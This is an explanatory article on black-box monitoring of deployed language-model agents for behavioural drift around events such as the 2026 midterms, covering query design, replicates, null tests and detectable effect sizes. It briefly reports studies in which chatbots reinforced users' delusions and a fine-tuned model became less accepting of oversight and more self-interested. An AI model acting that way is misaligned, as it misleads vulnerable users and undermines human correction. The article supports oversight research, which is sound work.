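# Monitoring Deployed Language-Model Agents for Behavioural Drift After External Events

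## What is monitored and how an event can change an agent's answers

Monitoring a language-model agent for behavioural drift means asking it the same questions on different dates and testing whether its answers have changed. For example, before the United States midterm elections of November 2026, a team at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had volunteers in five states ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whom to vote for in their Senate race, given an issue they cared about. In the last days before the vote, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the vote, it did so in 34 of 616, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). In the second round, however, the volunteers asked whom they *should have* voted for, so the counts alone can't separate the effect of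 the date from that of the new wording.

An agent is a language model together with its instructions, sources, tools and memory. A change to any of these can change its answers. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) notes that the environment can also alter an agent's behaviour, and gives the example of a system with a web crawler, a database and a language model. The crawler collects pages, and the model decides which are relevant enough to store and then answers from the database. If the web changes, the answers can change too, even though every part of the system is the same.

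Black-box monitoring uses only the questions put to a system and the answers it returns. Reading the model's internal activity directly is sensitive to changes, but it requires access that outsiders to a closed model do not have. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that asking the model whether it has changed is no substitute, because the same parameters that may have changed also produce its description of itself.

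An external event is something that happens outside the agent and that it did not cause, such as an election or an epidemic. Behavioural drift is a change over time in the distribution of an agent's answers to the same questions. It may be sudden or gradual, and it is not always bad. An agent asked who holds a Senate seat should answer differently once a new senator takes office. Kaplan's term "disposition drift" is narrower. It covers changes in stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, but not answers that changed because the news changed.

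### Routes from an event to an answer

An event can change an agent's answers most directly through the documents the agent reads. An agent with web search turns the question into a search and adds passages from the results to the text from which the model writes its answer, so new documents can change that answer. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, two models of its chatbot Claude, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, ran a web search on 92 and 95 per cent of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Bridgeford and Helm built a system in which only the documents were meant to change. They made 99 agents from one small model, gave each the tweets of a different member of Congress, and put the two most relevant tweets into the prompt for every question. The collection of tweets grew while the model stayed fixed.

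An event can also change an agent's answers more slowly, by changing what users discuss with it and so what it remembers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) explains that ChatGPT condenses a person's past conversations and draws on them in later replies, even when nobody asked it to remember anything. Elections change what people talk about, and Anthropic saw election-related use of Claude rise in the week of the 2024 presidential vote. In the Princeton samples, 41 per cent of users before the midterms and 50 per cent after had politics somewhere in their history, though those figures rely on ChatGPT's own summaries of what it remembered.

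Providers also edit instructions and safeguards. Anthropic publishes its apps' system prompts, the text it places ahead of every conversation. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models for some weeks to comply with US export controls. Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge only up to January 2025, so Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* include a notice about the suspension and state that the model has no other source for it. Without a web search, the app's answers about the suspension therefore come from text Anthropic added, while the model's full technical name stays the same. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other programs send questions to the model, so a monitor that works through the API would miss the edit.

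Election safeguards are often tied to the calendar. For the midterms, OpenAI added registration and polling information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and live vote counts from the Associated Press once polls had closed (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Two years earlier, OpenAI (2024) arranged for anyone who asked about results from election day onwards to see a message pointing them to news agencies and election boards. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, sort the companies' treatment of election questions into four kinds: building in facts from a trusted source, answering neutrally, sending the user elsewhere, and refusing. A company that moves from one treatment to another can change its answers on a whole topic at once. Users notice when answers change. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia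 voter reminded ChatGPT that it had once refused to discuss politics with him, then went through his ballot with it for hours. His memory of one refusal cannot show whether OpenAI had changed a rule, because he may have phrased his question differently the first time, or the refusal may have been chance.

A provider can also replace the model and keep its name. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found large differences between two releases of GPT-3.5 and between two of GPT-4, with performance improving on some tasks and worsening on others. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly on 2 October and stayed shifted. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI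 had pointed the name "gpt-4o" at a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model).

Another abrupt shift in the same data, on 3 September, has no known explanation. It appeared in several Claude and GPT models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had requested by a fixed, dated checkpoint. Two competing companies seldom change their models on the same day, so the cause may lie in the researchers' own set-up. Their queries to Perplexity moved to a new model version that day. The shared date doesn't establish a link, and Cen and colleagues leave the cause open, but a change in the monitor's own software can look like a change in the agent.

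Changes in how a provider runs an unchanged model are even less visible. The provider can store the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or cut the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers looked almost unaffected with reasoning on but clearly worse with reasoning off. Cen and colleagues saw smaller, irregular fluctuations in models that had no web access and ran at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from word choice, but they could not find the source.

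Finally, agents read what other agents write, so an event can reach an agent that never looks at the news. Bridgeford and Helm's tweets come from members of Congress who answer one another, debate the same bills and react to the same news, so a change in one member's tweets can spread to the material that another member's agent retrieves. An event's effects can also spread when one agent's report appears in another agent's search results.

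An event can act through documents, memory and other agents without any decision by the provider. Instructions and safeguards change only when somebody decides to change them, and that decision may or may not concern the event. Model replacements and serving changes mostly follow the provider's own timetable, though an event could in principle hurry one along. The timing of a change is a poor guide to whether an event caused it, as the Haiku system prompts show. When Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, looked at the Haiku page on 2 September, its latest entry was from January. Anthropic then published versions dated 23 October and 9 November, on either side of the midterms of 3 November. The November edit updated the list of Anthropic's products, and the prompt's notice about elections covers only the 2024 presidential race. But anyone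 comparing answers from before and after the vote might well have taken the edit for a response to the election, because it fell between the two sets of answers.

### Four questions about a change

It helps to ask separately whether an agent's answers changed, by how much, why, and whether the change matters, because answering one of these questions does little to answer the next.

A change can be statistically clear but very small, or have little practical effect. In Princeton's first round of questions, switching on ChatGPT's memory shifted the political slant of its answers by more than its ordinary variation. Chance alone would produce such a shift less than one time in a thousand, but the shift was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict how men and women would vote, and after 3 September 2024 it began these refusals with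 an apology. That difference was consistent enough across questions to be statistically detectable, but it probably did not affect any voters.

The rise from 2 named candidates to 34 is probably too large to be due to chance, but it is still unclear whether the end of the election or the past tense caused it. Whether a change matters depends on what people do with the answers. The researchers quoted in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) tested seven chatbots in October 2026. They judged 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics to be outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9 per cent to contain errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Drift that changes the rate of misleading errors deserves more attention than drift that changes only the rate of outdated or inaccurate answers.

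### Answers as draws from a distribution

An agent asked the same question twice will usually word its answers differently, and sometimes the answers differ in substance. The standard approach treats each answer to a question *q* as a draw from a probability distribution over possible answers, written *P*(*q*). Suppose an agent declines to name a candidate 95% of the time and names one the other 5%. Two of its answers will disagree nearly one time in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) even though the agent hasn't changed. Drift is a change in *P*(*q*) between two dates, and a single pair of answers is almost no evidence of it.

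Monitoring therefore requires replicates, which are several answers to the same question at the same date. Bridgeford and Helm collected 25 for every question, agent and date. When answers fall into a few kinds, such as "names a candidate" and "declines", counting the answers of each kind is enough. For free text, a separate program first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Bridgeford and Helm's case) arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together. "Polls close at 8 pm" and "You can vote until eight in the evening" should be close to each other and far from a fudge recipe. The monitor can then average the embeddings from each date and measure the distance between the averages.

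That distance will almost never be zero, even for an unchanged agent. So the test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed. In the example, this means the agent still names a candidate in 5 per cent of its answers. Formally, the assumption is that *P*(*q*) is the same at both dates for every question asked. The test reports a change when the data would be surprising under that assumption.

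The test can report a change that did not happen or miss one that did. The probability of the first error is the false-alarm rate (also called the Type I error rate). At a rate of 5 per cent, 20 comparisons of an agent that never changes will produce about one false report. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. If an agent that never named candidates begins to do so in 5 per cent of its answers, a batch of 20 new replicates will contain no such answer 36 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), so no test on that batch can have more than 64 per cent power. With 100 replicates, the chance of seeing no such answer falls below 1 per cent.

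A permutation test measures how surprising a change is without assuming a particular distribution. For example, if none of ten answers from before an event names a candidate and three of ten from after it do, the test pools all 20 answers, shuffles the date labels many times, and counts how often all three land in the "after" group. This happens in about 11 per cent of shuffles, so the evidence of a change is weak. If six of the later answers had named a candidate, all six would land in that group in only about 0.5 per cent of shuffles. The test also works with distances between embeddings instead of counts.

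All of this makes the simplest assumption available, that given the question and the date, each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. Bridgeford and Helm state this assumption explicitly and think it suits their system, where every question arrives on its own. They say it fails for agents that keep track of a conversation, adapt to what came earlier or react to the order of the questions.

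When an agent has memory or is in an ongoing conversation, its answer depends on history as well as on the question. A voter in West Virginia, for example, told ChatGPT which kinds of Republican he would support before he asked about particular candidates, and when he raised immigration, the reply built on what they had already discussed. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, criticise fixed test questions in general because each one stands alone, whereas in real use meaning builds up over an exchange. Starting a fresh session for each question helps only if the agent carries nothing over between sessions.

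A monitor that treats answers from the same conversation as independent can report drift when the agent has not changed. Suppose an agent names a candidate at the start of half its conversations, declines in the other half, and then sticks to whatever it did first. Somebody asks it the same question ten times in one conversation before an election and ten times in another afterwards. Even if the agent has not changed, the two conversations will disagree in all ten answers half the time. A permutation test that shuffles single answers would give each such split a p-value of about 1 in 92,000, so its false-alarm rate would be 50 per cent.

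## Choosing the questions, the point of access and the schedule

How a researcher reaches an agent partly determines whether it carries anything over from one session to the next. A researcher can send questions to a model through its API, open new accounts in the consumer product, or recruit real users to ask the questions from their own accounts. The instructions, tools and memory differ in each case, so these are in effect different agents, even if the model has the same name.

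### The API, the product or users' own accounts

The API is the cheapest option and the easiest to control. The researcher chooses the system prompt, the temperature and often a specific dated version of the model, and each request has no conversation history unless it includes earlier messages. Auditors typically use the API for these reasons. However, most of the public uses the app, which can behave quite differently.

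*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the chat site, using 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudo-science. Another model, Kimi K2, played a troubled user for 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on each, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as on the site, and it referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often on the site. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran the other way. OpenAI's documentation describes both API models as versions for testing how the chat site behaves, so the differences were not simply due to choosing the wrong API models. Each condition had only 14 conversations and the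 graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the team used.

Differences also appear on short, standardised questions. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks (question sets with fixed scoring). They ran every question five times, sending it to the API and the web interface within seconds so that an update was unlikely to fall between the two. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Two runs of the same question were also more often both right or both wrong through the API (96.9 per cent of the time) than through the interface (94.8 per cent). Adding publicly circulating copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests made the API about as inconsistent as the interface but barely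 reduced the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. A provider may also serve different checkpoints through the API and the interface under one name, which the researchers could not check.

Anyone who wants to report on what the public sees has to question the app, because it can change while the API stays the same, as when Anthropic edits its apps' system prompts. A constant gap between the two would matter little, since a monitor compares each access point with itself on another date. The API works better as a second series, because a change that appears in both series on the same day is less likely to come from the app's own instructions.

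New accounts in the app still lack a real user's history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with repeated API calls to the same models. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the API answers and 35 per cent of the answers from users' accounts. The API calls lacked the app's instructions as well as the users' histories, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from personalisation. The researchers also simulated users, which they called "sock puppets", by adding a chat history or a personal profile to API requests. The profiles tended to produce more varied answers than the real accounts did. Simulated users can therefore add variety, but they don't necessarily reproduce the mix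 of answers that real people get.

Princeton CITP had each of its 160 participants ask every question four times in the same account, twice with memory on and twice with it off, to separate the effect of memory from the effects of the rest of the ChatGPT app. A browser extension sent the questions and recorded the replies, and participants could hide personal details before sharing their data. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the account isn't anonymous.

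Studies in real accounts are hard to repeat often. Wang, Ho and Koyejo used only 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests. The memory stored in a participant's account also grows between rounds and may include the monitor's questions. It makes sense to save real accounts for a few rounds with the same people around an event with a known date, and to use new accounts with memory off for the regular series. Even then, a provider's terms of service may restrict automated use of the app.

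Wang, Baumann and colleagues also switched off web search where they could, to compare the API and the app without it. When monitoring for the effects of an external event, search should normally stay on, because it is the most direct way for news to reach an answer.

### Questions the event should and should not affect

A query set needs some questions related to the event and some that the event should not affect. Bridgeford and Helm had ChatGPT write three sets of 100 questions for their congressional agents. One covered public health, because the event was the COVID-19 pandemic. Another covered immigration, the economy, LGBTQ rights and climate change, where ordinary political change might affect the answers. The third set, the control, covered candy and chocolate. If the candy answers change as much as the health answers, the likely cause is something general, such as a shift in writing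 style or a fault in the software that processes the answers.

A monitor needs control questions both on the event's own topic and on unrelated topics. An election safeguard can affect every question about elections and none about candy, so a researcher whose only control questions were about candy could mistake the safeguard's effect for an effect of the news. Cen and colleagues therefore divided their election questions into those whose answers might change with the campaign and those whose answers should stay the same, and added 32 questions from standard benchmarks. For example, "Who is ahead in the Ohio polls?" would belong to the first group and "How many senators does each state have?" to the second. If answers about the number of senators change, campaign news is unlikely to be the cause.

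The wording has to stay fixed because a small change in a question can have as much effect as a new model. For *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 on prime numbers, asking each question with and without a request to think step by step. With the request, accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March 2023 to 51.1 per cent in June, a loss of about 33 points. Without it, accuracy fell from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent, a loss of less than 9 points. The measured effect of an update can therefore depend on the wording, which is also a reason to use several wordings side by side and keep each unchanged. Cen and colleagues combined 573 questions with 22 variations to produce 12,606 queries. Some variations told the model something about the user ("I am a Democrat") or asked it to explain its reasoning.

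A question can change meaning after an event even if its wording stays the same. "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?" makes little sense once the polls have closed, and putting it in the past tense makes the answers harder to compare with those from before the vote. "Which candidate in the 2026 Texas Senate race has the stronger plan for the cost of living?" makes sense both before and after the vote.

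Questions are best written before the event. Bridgeford and Helm's instructions to ChatGPT requested public-health topics that had been relevant between 2016 and 2025, so the questions could draw on the pandemic. That is reasonable for checking whether a method can find a change that probably happened, but it may overstate how well a set written in 2019 would have done. They could also question their agents "as of" 2018 because the tweets carried dates and they ran the model themselves. Nobody can query a commercial product as it was last month.

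For an election, researchers know the date and most of the candidates well in advance, but some useful questions only arise later. Princeton's participants asked what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron, a question nobody could have written in the summer. Late questions should be added as a separate group with its own starting date, not substituted for old ones. Researchers can't plan for an epidemic this way, so the only questions with earlier answers to compare against will be those in whatever broad set was already running.

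There is no rule for when a query set is broad enough, as Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge. They warn that results depend on the choice of questions, especially when these cover a narrow subject or largely repeat one another. In their simulations, the test responded to the total amount of change across the set, so a large change on a few questions could be as visible as a small one on many. Including some irrelevant questions may therefore be less of a concern, but no test can find a change on a subject the questions don't cover. Two people can partially check coverage by writing sets separately from the same brief. If the sets lead to different conclusions, at least one of them probably leaves out something important.

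### The prime-number dispute

The best-known early report of drift shows how a query set can make a real change misleading. In the first version of their study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March 2023 to 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

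Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. On such a set, a model scores 100 per cent if it always answers "prime" and zero if it never does, even if it cannot tell primes from other numbers. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4's March version called almost all of them prime, while its June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4 had swapped one guess for another. Its behaviour had changed drastically, but the original test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

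The fall from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent comes from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June figure supports the objection, because that version answered "composite" 99.7 per cent of the time, which gives about 50 per cent accuracy on a balanced set. The March figure fits less well. If the March version again recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must have recognised about 70 per cent of the composites to reach 84.0 per cent overall, whereas a model that always guessed "prime" would have recognised none.

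The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement over whether GPT-4 got worse between March and June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95 per cent of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March version could apparently spot easy composites but not hard ones.

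The two teams even read the same answer differently. The March version's answer about 19,997 lists the primes to divide by and then states that none of them is a factor. Chen, Zaharia and Zou present this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the answer contains none of the divisions.

A monitor should ask questions with different correct answers and record what the agent answered as well as whether it was right. For example, it should ask "Can I register to vote on election day?" about both Maine, where the answer is yes, and Texas, where it is no. If it asked only about Maine, an agent that started answering yes to everything would seem to have become better informed.

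### Dates and replicates

Two rounds of questions are enough to compare two versions of a model, but studying an event takes more, because two rounds don't show how much the answers change when nothing has happened. Cen and colleagues questioned GPT-4o almost daily, which let them trace a shift in its answers to a new checkpoint. If they had run rounds only in July and November 2024, they might well have attributed the shift to the election. *ChatLog* (2023), an early collection of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, combined monthly and daily rounds to catch changes that a comparison of a few fixed versions would miss.

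Results from a single day can also mislead. In *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of many models, every model's accuracy fluctuated enough from 17 to 31 August 2026 to change the daily rankings. Some of this may be chance rather than change in the models, and only replicates can separate the two. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports on one model that answered a physics task ten times at each time point. Its accuracy varied with the hour and the day of the week, while the weekly averages hardly moved. A monitor should therefore run at the same hours on the same weekdays. It should also shuffle the questions within each run, because otherwise the control questions may all be sent at night and the election questions in the morning.

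Bridgeford and Helm's 14 dates were about six months apart, long enough for many things besides a pandemic to affect the answers. Runs shortly before and after the event leave fewer other explanations for a change. Runs on consecutive days long before the event show how much the answers vary from one day to the next without it.

For a given number of answers, a researcher can ask more questions or collect more replicates of each. Bridgeford and Helm varied each in simulations of a small change. With 25 replicates, power passed 90 per cent at about 25 questions, or 625 answers per agent and date. With 10 questions, it came close to 100 per cent at about 60 replicates, or 600 answers. So the total seems to matter more than the split, at least in a simulation where the change affects the answers to every question. A real event doesn't affect the answers to every question, which is a reason to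 prefer more questions. But their test gave more false alarms when there were few replicates, so cutting them to a handful is risky.

### A budget for one product

Bridgeford and Helm's full design required 10,395,000 answers (100 questions × 25 replicates × 14 dates × 99 agents × 3 query sets). This was feasible because they ran a small model on their own hardware. The run took about 126 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

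Monitoring one product requires only one agent, which reduces the same design to 105,000 answers. That is still too many for a consumer app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, to stay within the providers' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, collecting the answers for one date would take more than six days. The reduced design below has 30 questions close to the event, 15 partly related and 15 controls, so each date fits into half a day.

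| | 99 congressional agents | One product, same design | One product, reduced design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Replicates | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Dates | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Answers per date | 742,500 | 7,500 | 600 |
| Answers in total | 10,395,000 | 105,000 | 8,400 |
| Time per date | about 9 processor-hours | 150 hours at 150 questions per 3 hours | 12 hours at the same pace |

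The smaller design can support a claim about election questions as a group, but rarely one about a particular question. If the agent starts naming a candidate in 5 per cent of its answers to the 30 close questions, about 15 of the 300 answers in each run will name one. For any single question, though, none of the ten replicates will name a candidate 60 per cent of the time.

The 14 runs could form seven pairs, each on a Wednesday and Thursday of the same week, with four pairs spread over the two months before a Tuesday election and three after it. The last run before the vote and the first after it would then be six days apart. A parallel series through the API has fewer practical limits and could keep all 25 replicates, or 1,500 answers per run.

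For tests run in users' own accounts, money is better spent on recruiting more people than on repeating questions. Answers from one account share a history, so a hundred answers from one person are weak evidence of what other people see. Princeton collected four answers per question, which was enough to compare memory on with memory off and to see how much two answers in the same setting differ.

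### What to record

A model's name is a poor record of what the researcher tested. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those from another project's test in mid-August, which used the same 14 opening messages and the same grader model. In August, the API model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the balance had reversed by a similar factor. Without the dates, the two results would look contradictory. ChatGPT-4o's scores were about the same in both tests, so a difference in set-up is a less likely explanation for the reversal.

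The route a question takes matters as well. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to different providers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes a 25-turn test for gateways that silently drop earlier messages or cut answers short. A change of gateway could therefore look like drift in the model. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that a deployed system may also send different requests to different models. An outsider can see only part of this, but should save whatever is visible:

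- the exact question, its group, its place in the run, and the date and time with the time zone
- the access point, account, subscription plan and any gateway, with the model name requested and any more specific identifier that came back
- the temperature and reasoning level, whether search and memory were on, and the system prompt, if the researcher wrote it or the provider publishes it
- the searches the agent ran and the sources it cited
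- the complete answer, including refusals and error messages, and the version of the program that scored it

Saved sources allow comparisons that scores alone do not allow. Princeton CITP found that ChatGPT cited government websites less often with memory on, by 1.1 percentage points. Saved complete answers let other people check the scoring. Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted GPT-4's code as a failure if it did not run as the model had written it. They reported that the June version had begun to add text around the code, which was enough to fail the test. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that Chen's team had not checked whether the code itself was correct. Because Chen's team had published the answers, anyone could remove the extra text and run the code again.

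## Measuring how much an unchanged system varies

To interpret a difference between an agent's answers on two dates, a researcher needs to know how much the answers vary when the agent hasn't changed. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned (roughly, unsafe) answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. With 1,000 answers per date, that is a rise from four misaligned answers to nine. If the model had not changed, 13 misaligned answers would still split at least this unevenly between the two dates about 27 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of this size, the researcher needs about 4,000 independent answers per date.

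To measure ordinary variation, a researcher runs a null test by putting the same questions to the same system twice, scoring both sets of answers in the same way and comparing them. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model run on a local machine. For each prompt, Nicholson divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the average was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.05 over 20 runs and about 0.03 over 30. For a prompt sent 30 times, the averages correspond to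 about seven distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini and about three from Llama.

The measure divides the number of distinct answers by the number of runs, so a score of 0.24 doesn't show, as Nicholson takes it to, that gpt-4o-mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time. Seven distinct answers in 30 runs could be one answer given 24 times and six given once each, in which case two runs would disagree 37 per cent of the time. If the seven answers were about equally common, two runs would nearly always disagree. The measure also treats any change of wording as a new answer, so "Polls close at 8 pm" and "Polls close at eight" count as two. This was a small study by one author, and its results concern wording more than substance.

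The variation comes largely from the way servers process requests. Computers round long decimals when they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually processes a prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and that a different batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digits can decide which one the model outputs, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The rest of the answer may then differ too. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these rounding differences also affect text generated at higher temperatures, though the effect is smaller for short answers because they contain fewer words that could change.

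An outsider can't eliminate this variation because it depends partly on what other people are asking at the same moment. It may also explain some of the small fluctuations that Cen and colleagues found at temperature zero but could not trace to a cause.

### Kaplan's null test

Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. The questions covered whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require (self-interest), whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests.

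For each of the first two tendencies, Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions, called stems. Another model worded each stem in six ways, giving 180 prompts per tendency. The harmful requests were 35 single questions from HarmBench, a standard test set. A separate model, the classifier, then labelled each answer as aligned (acceptable) or not.

Kaplan compared each answer with the other sample's answer to the same prompt. Some questions draw far more unacceptable answers than others, and pairing stops those differences from adding noise. To find the margin of error, a program drew 30 stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average difference. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results formed the 95 per cent interval.

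The program drew whole stems, each with all six wordings, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to change together. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. When the variance triples, 180 prompts provide only as much information as 60 independent ones, so treating all 180 as independent would produce false alarms.

Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for this difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for accepting oversight and in none for harmful requests. These results are reassuring, but 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent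 would also give two or fewer false alarms about 22 per cent of the time.

Scores can also vary between server instances, which matters when monitoring over weeks. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different instances, its self-interest scores differed by up to about 3 points. Two samples taken minutes apart on one server would not show this variation, but the Wednesday and Thursday pairs in the reduced design could.

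Nobody outside the company can be sure that a commercial system stayed the same between Wednesday's run and Thursday's. Randomly splitting one run's answers into two halves gives a comparison that an update is unlikely to affect. If the halves agree but the two days do not, either the day-to-day noise is large or something changed overnight. Comparing several pairs of days helps to distinguish the two, because ordinary noise should appear in most pairs and an update in only one or two.

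### The smallest change a monitor can detect

The noise determines the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a monitor would detect with a given power, usually 80 per cent. It depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured difference below that threshold half the time, so power would be only 50 per cent. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the average. The true change must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

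minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For 90 per cent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the smallest detectable change grows by about 16 per cent.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. If 30 stems are enough to detect a change of 8 points, as in one of Kaplan's comparisons, detecting a change of 5 points takes 30 × (8/5)² stems, or about 77. The table shows the same calculation for three of Kaplan's self-interest comparisons.

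| Model and setting | Aligned answers, approximately | Detectable change with 30 stems | Stems needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | 3.2 points | 13 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 8.0 points | 77 |
| Llama | 63% | 10.8 points | 140 |

The rows differ mostly because of their starting rates. A model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer produces little noise, so a small fall is easy to see. However, a model that starts at 95 per cent has almost no room to rise, so a monitor would probably miss an improvement. Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model starts away from both ends of the scale.

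The reduced design for one product collects 300 answers per run to the 30 questions closest to the event. If an agent gives a certain kind of answer half the time, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about 4 percentage points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 11 points. If it does so only 5 per cent of the time, the rate would have to rise to about 11 per cent before the design could detect the change. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, and would be larger if changes varied a great deal from question to question.

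Kaplan also measured how much of the noise came from the classifier, by scoring the same answers twice, and how much came from the models' own randomness, by using the null test. In six self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96 per cent. The rest came from real differences between the models that varied from question to question. Using more questions would therefore have improved precision, but a better classifier would barely have helped.

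### When a monitor finds no change

A monitor may find no change because its test was too weak. Kaplan therefore reports an equivalence bound with each finding of no change, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the researcher must rule out a large rise and a large fall separately, each at the 5 per cent level.

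Two of Kaplan's results have different bounds, though neither is statistically significant. In one, a model's score fell by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points, which rules out a change of 5 points. In the other, the score fell by 4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2 points, which is consistent with a fall of 9.

Kaplan used 5 points as a rough threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not formally fix it before taking the measurements. Anyone setting up a monitor should fix the "no effect" range in advance and base it on what would matter to users, so it should be narrower for wrong registration deadlines than for apologies.

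### The effect of reasoning

The bound of 2.9 points applies only to the settings that Kaplan tested, and turning reasoning off gave a very different result. Kaplan "fine-tuned" (trained further) a copy of Qwen on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers to 75 per cent of them. Kaplan compared it with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The harmful copy gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often than the other copy with reasoning on, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning off.

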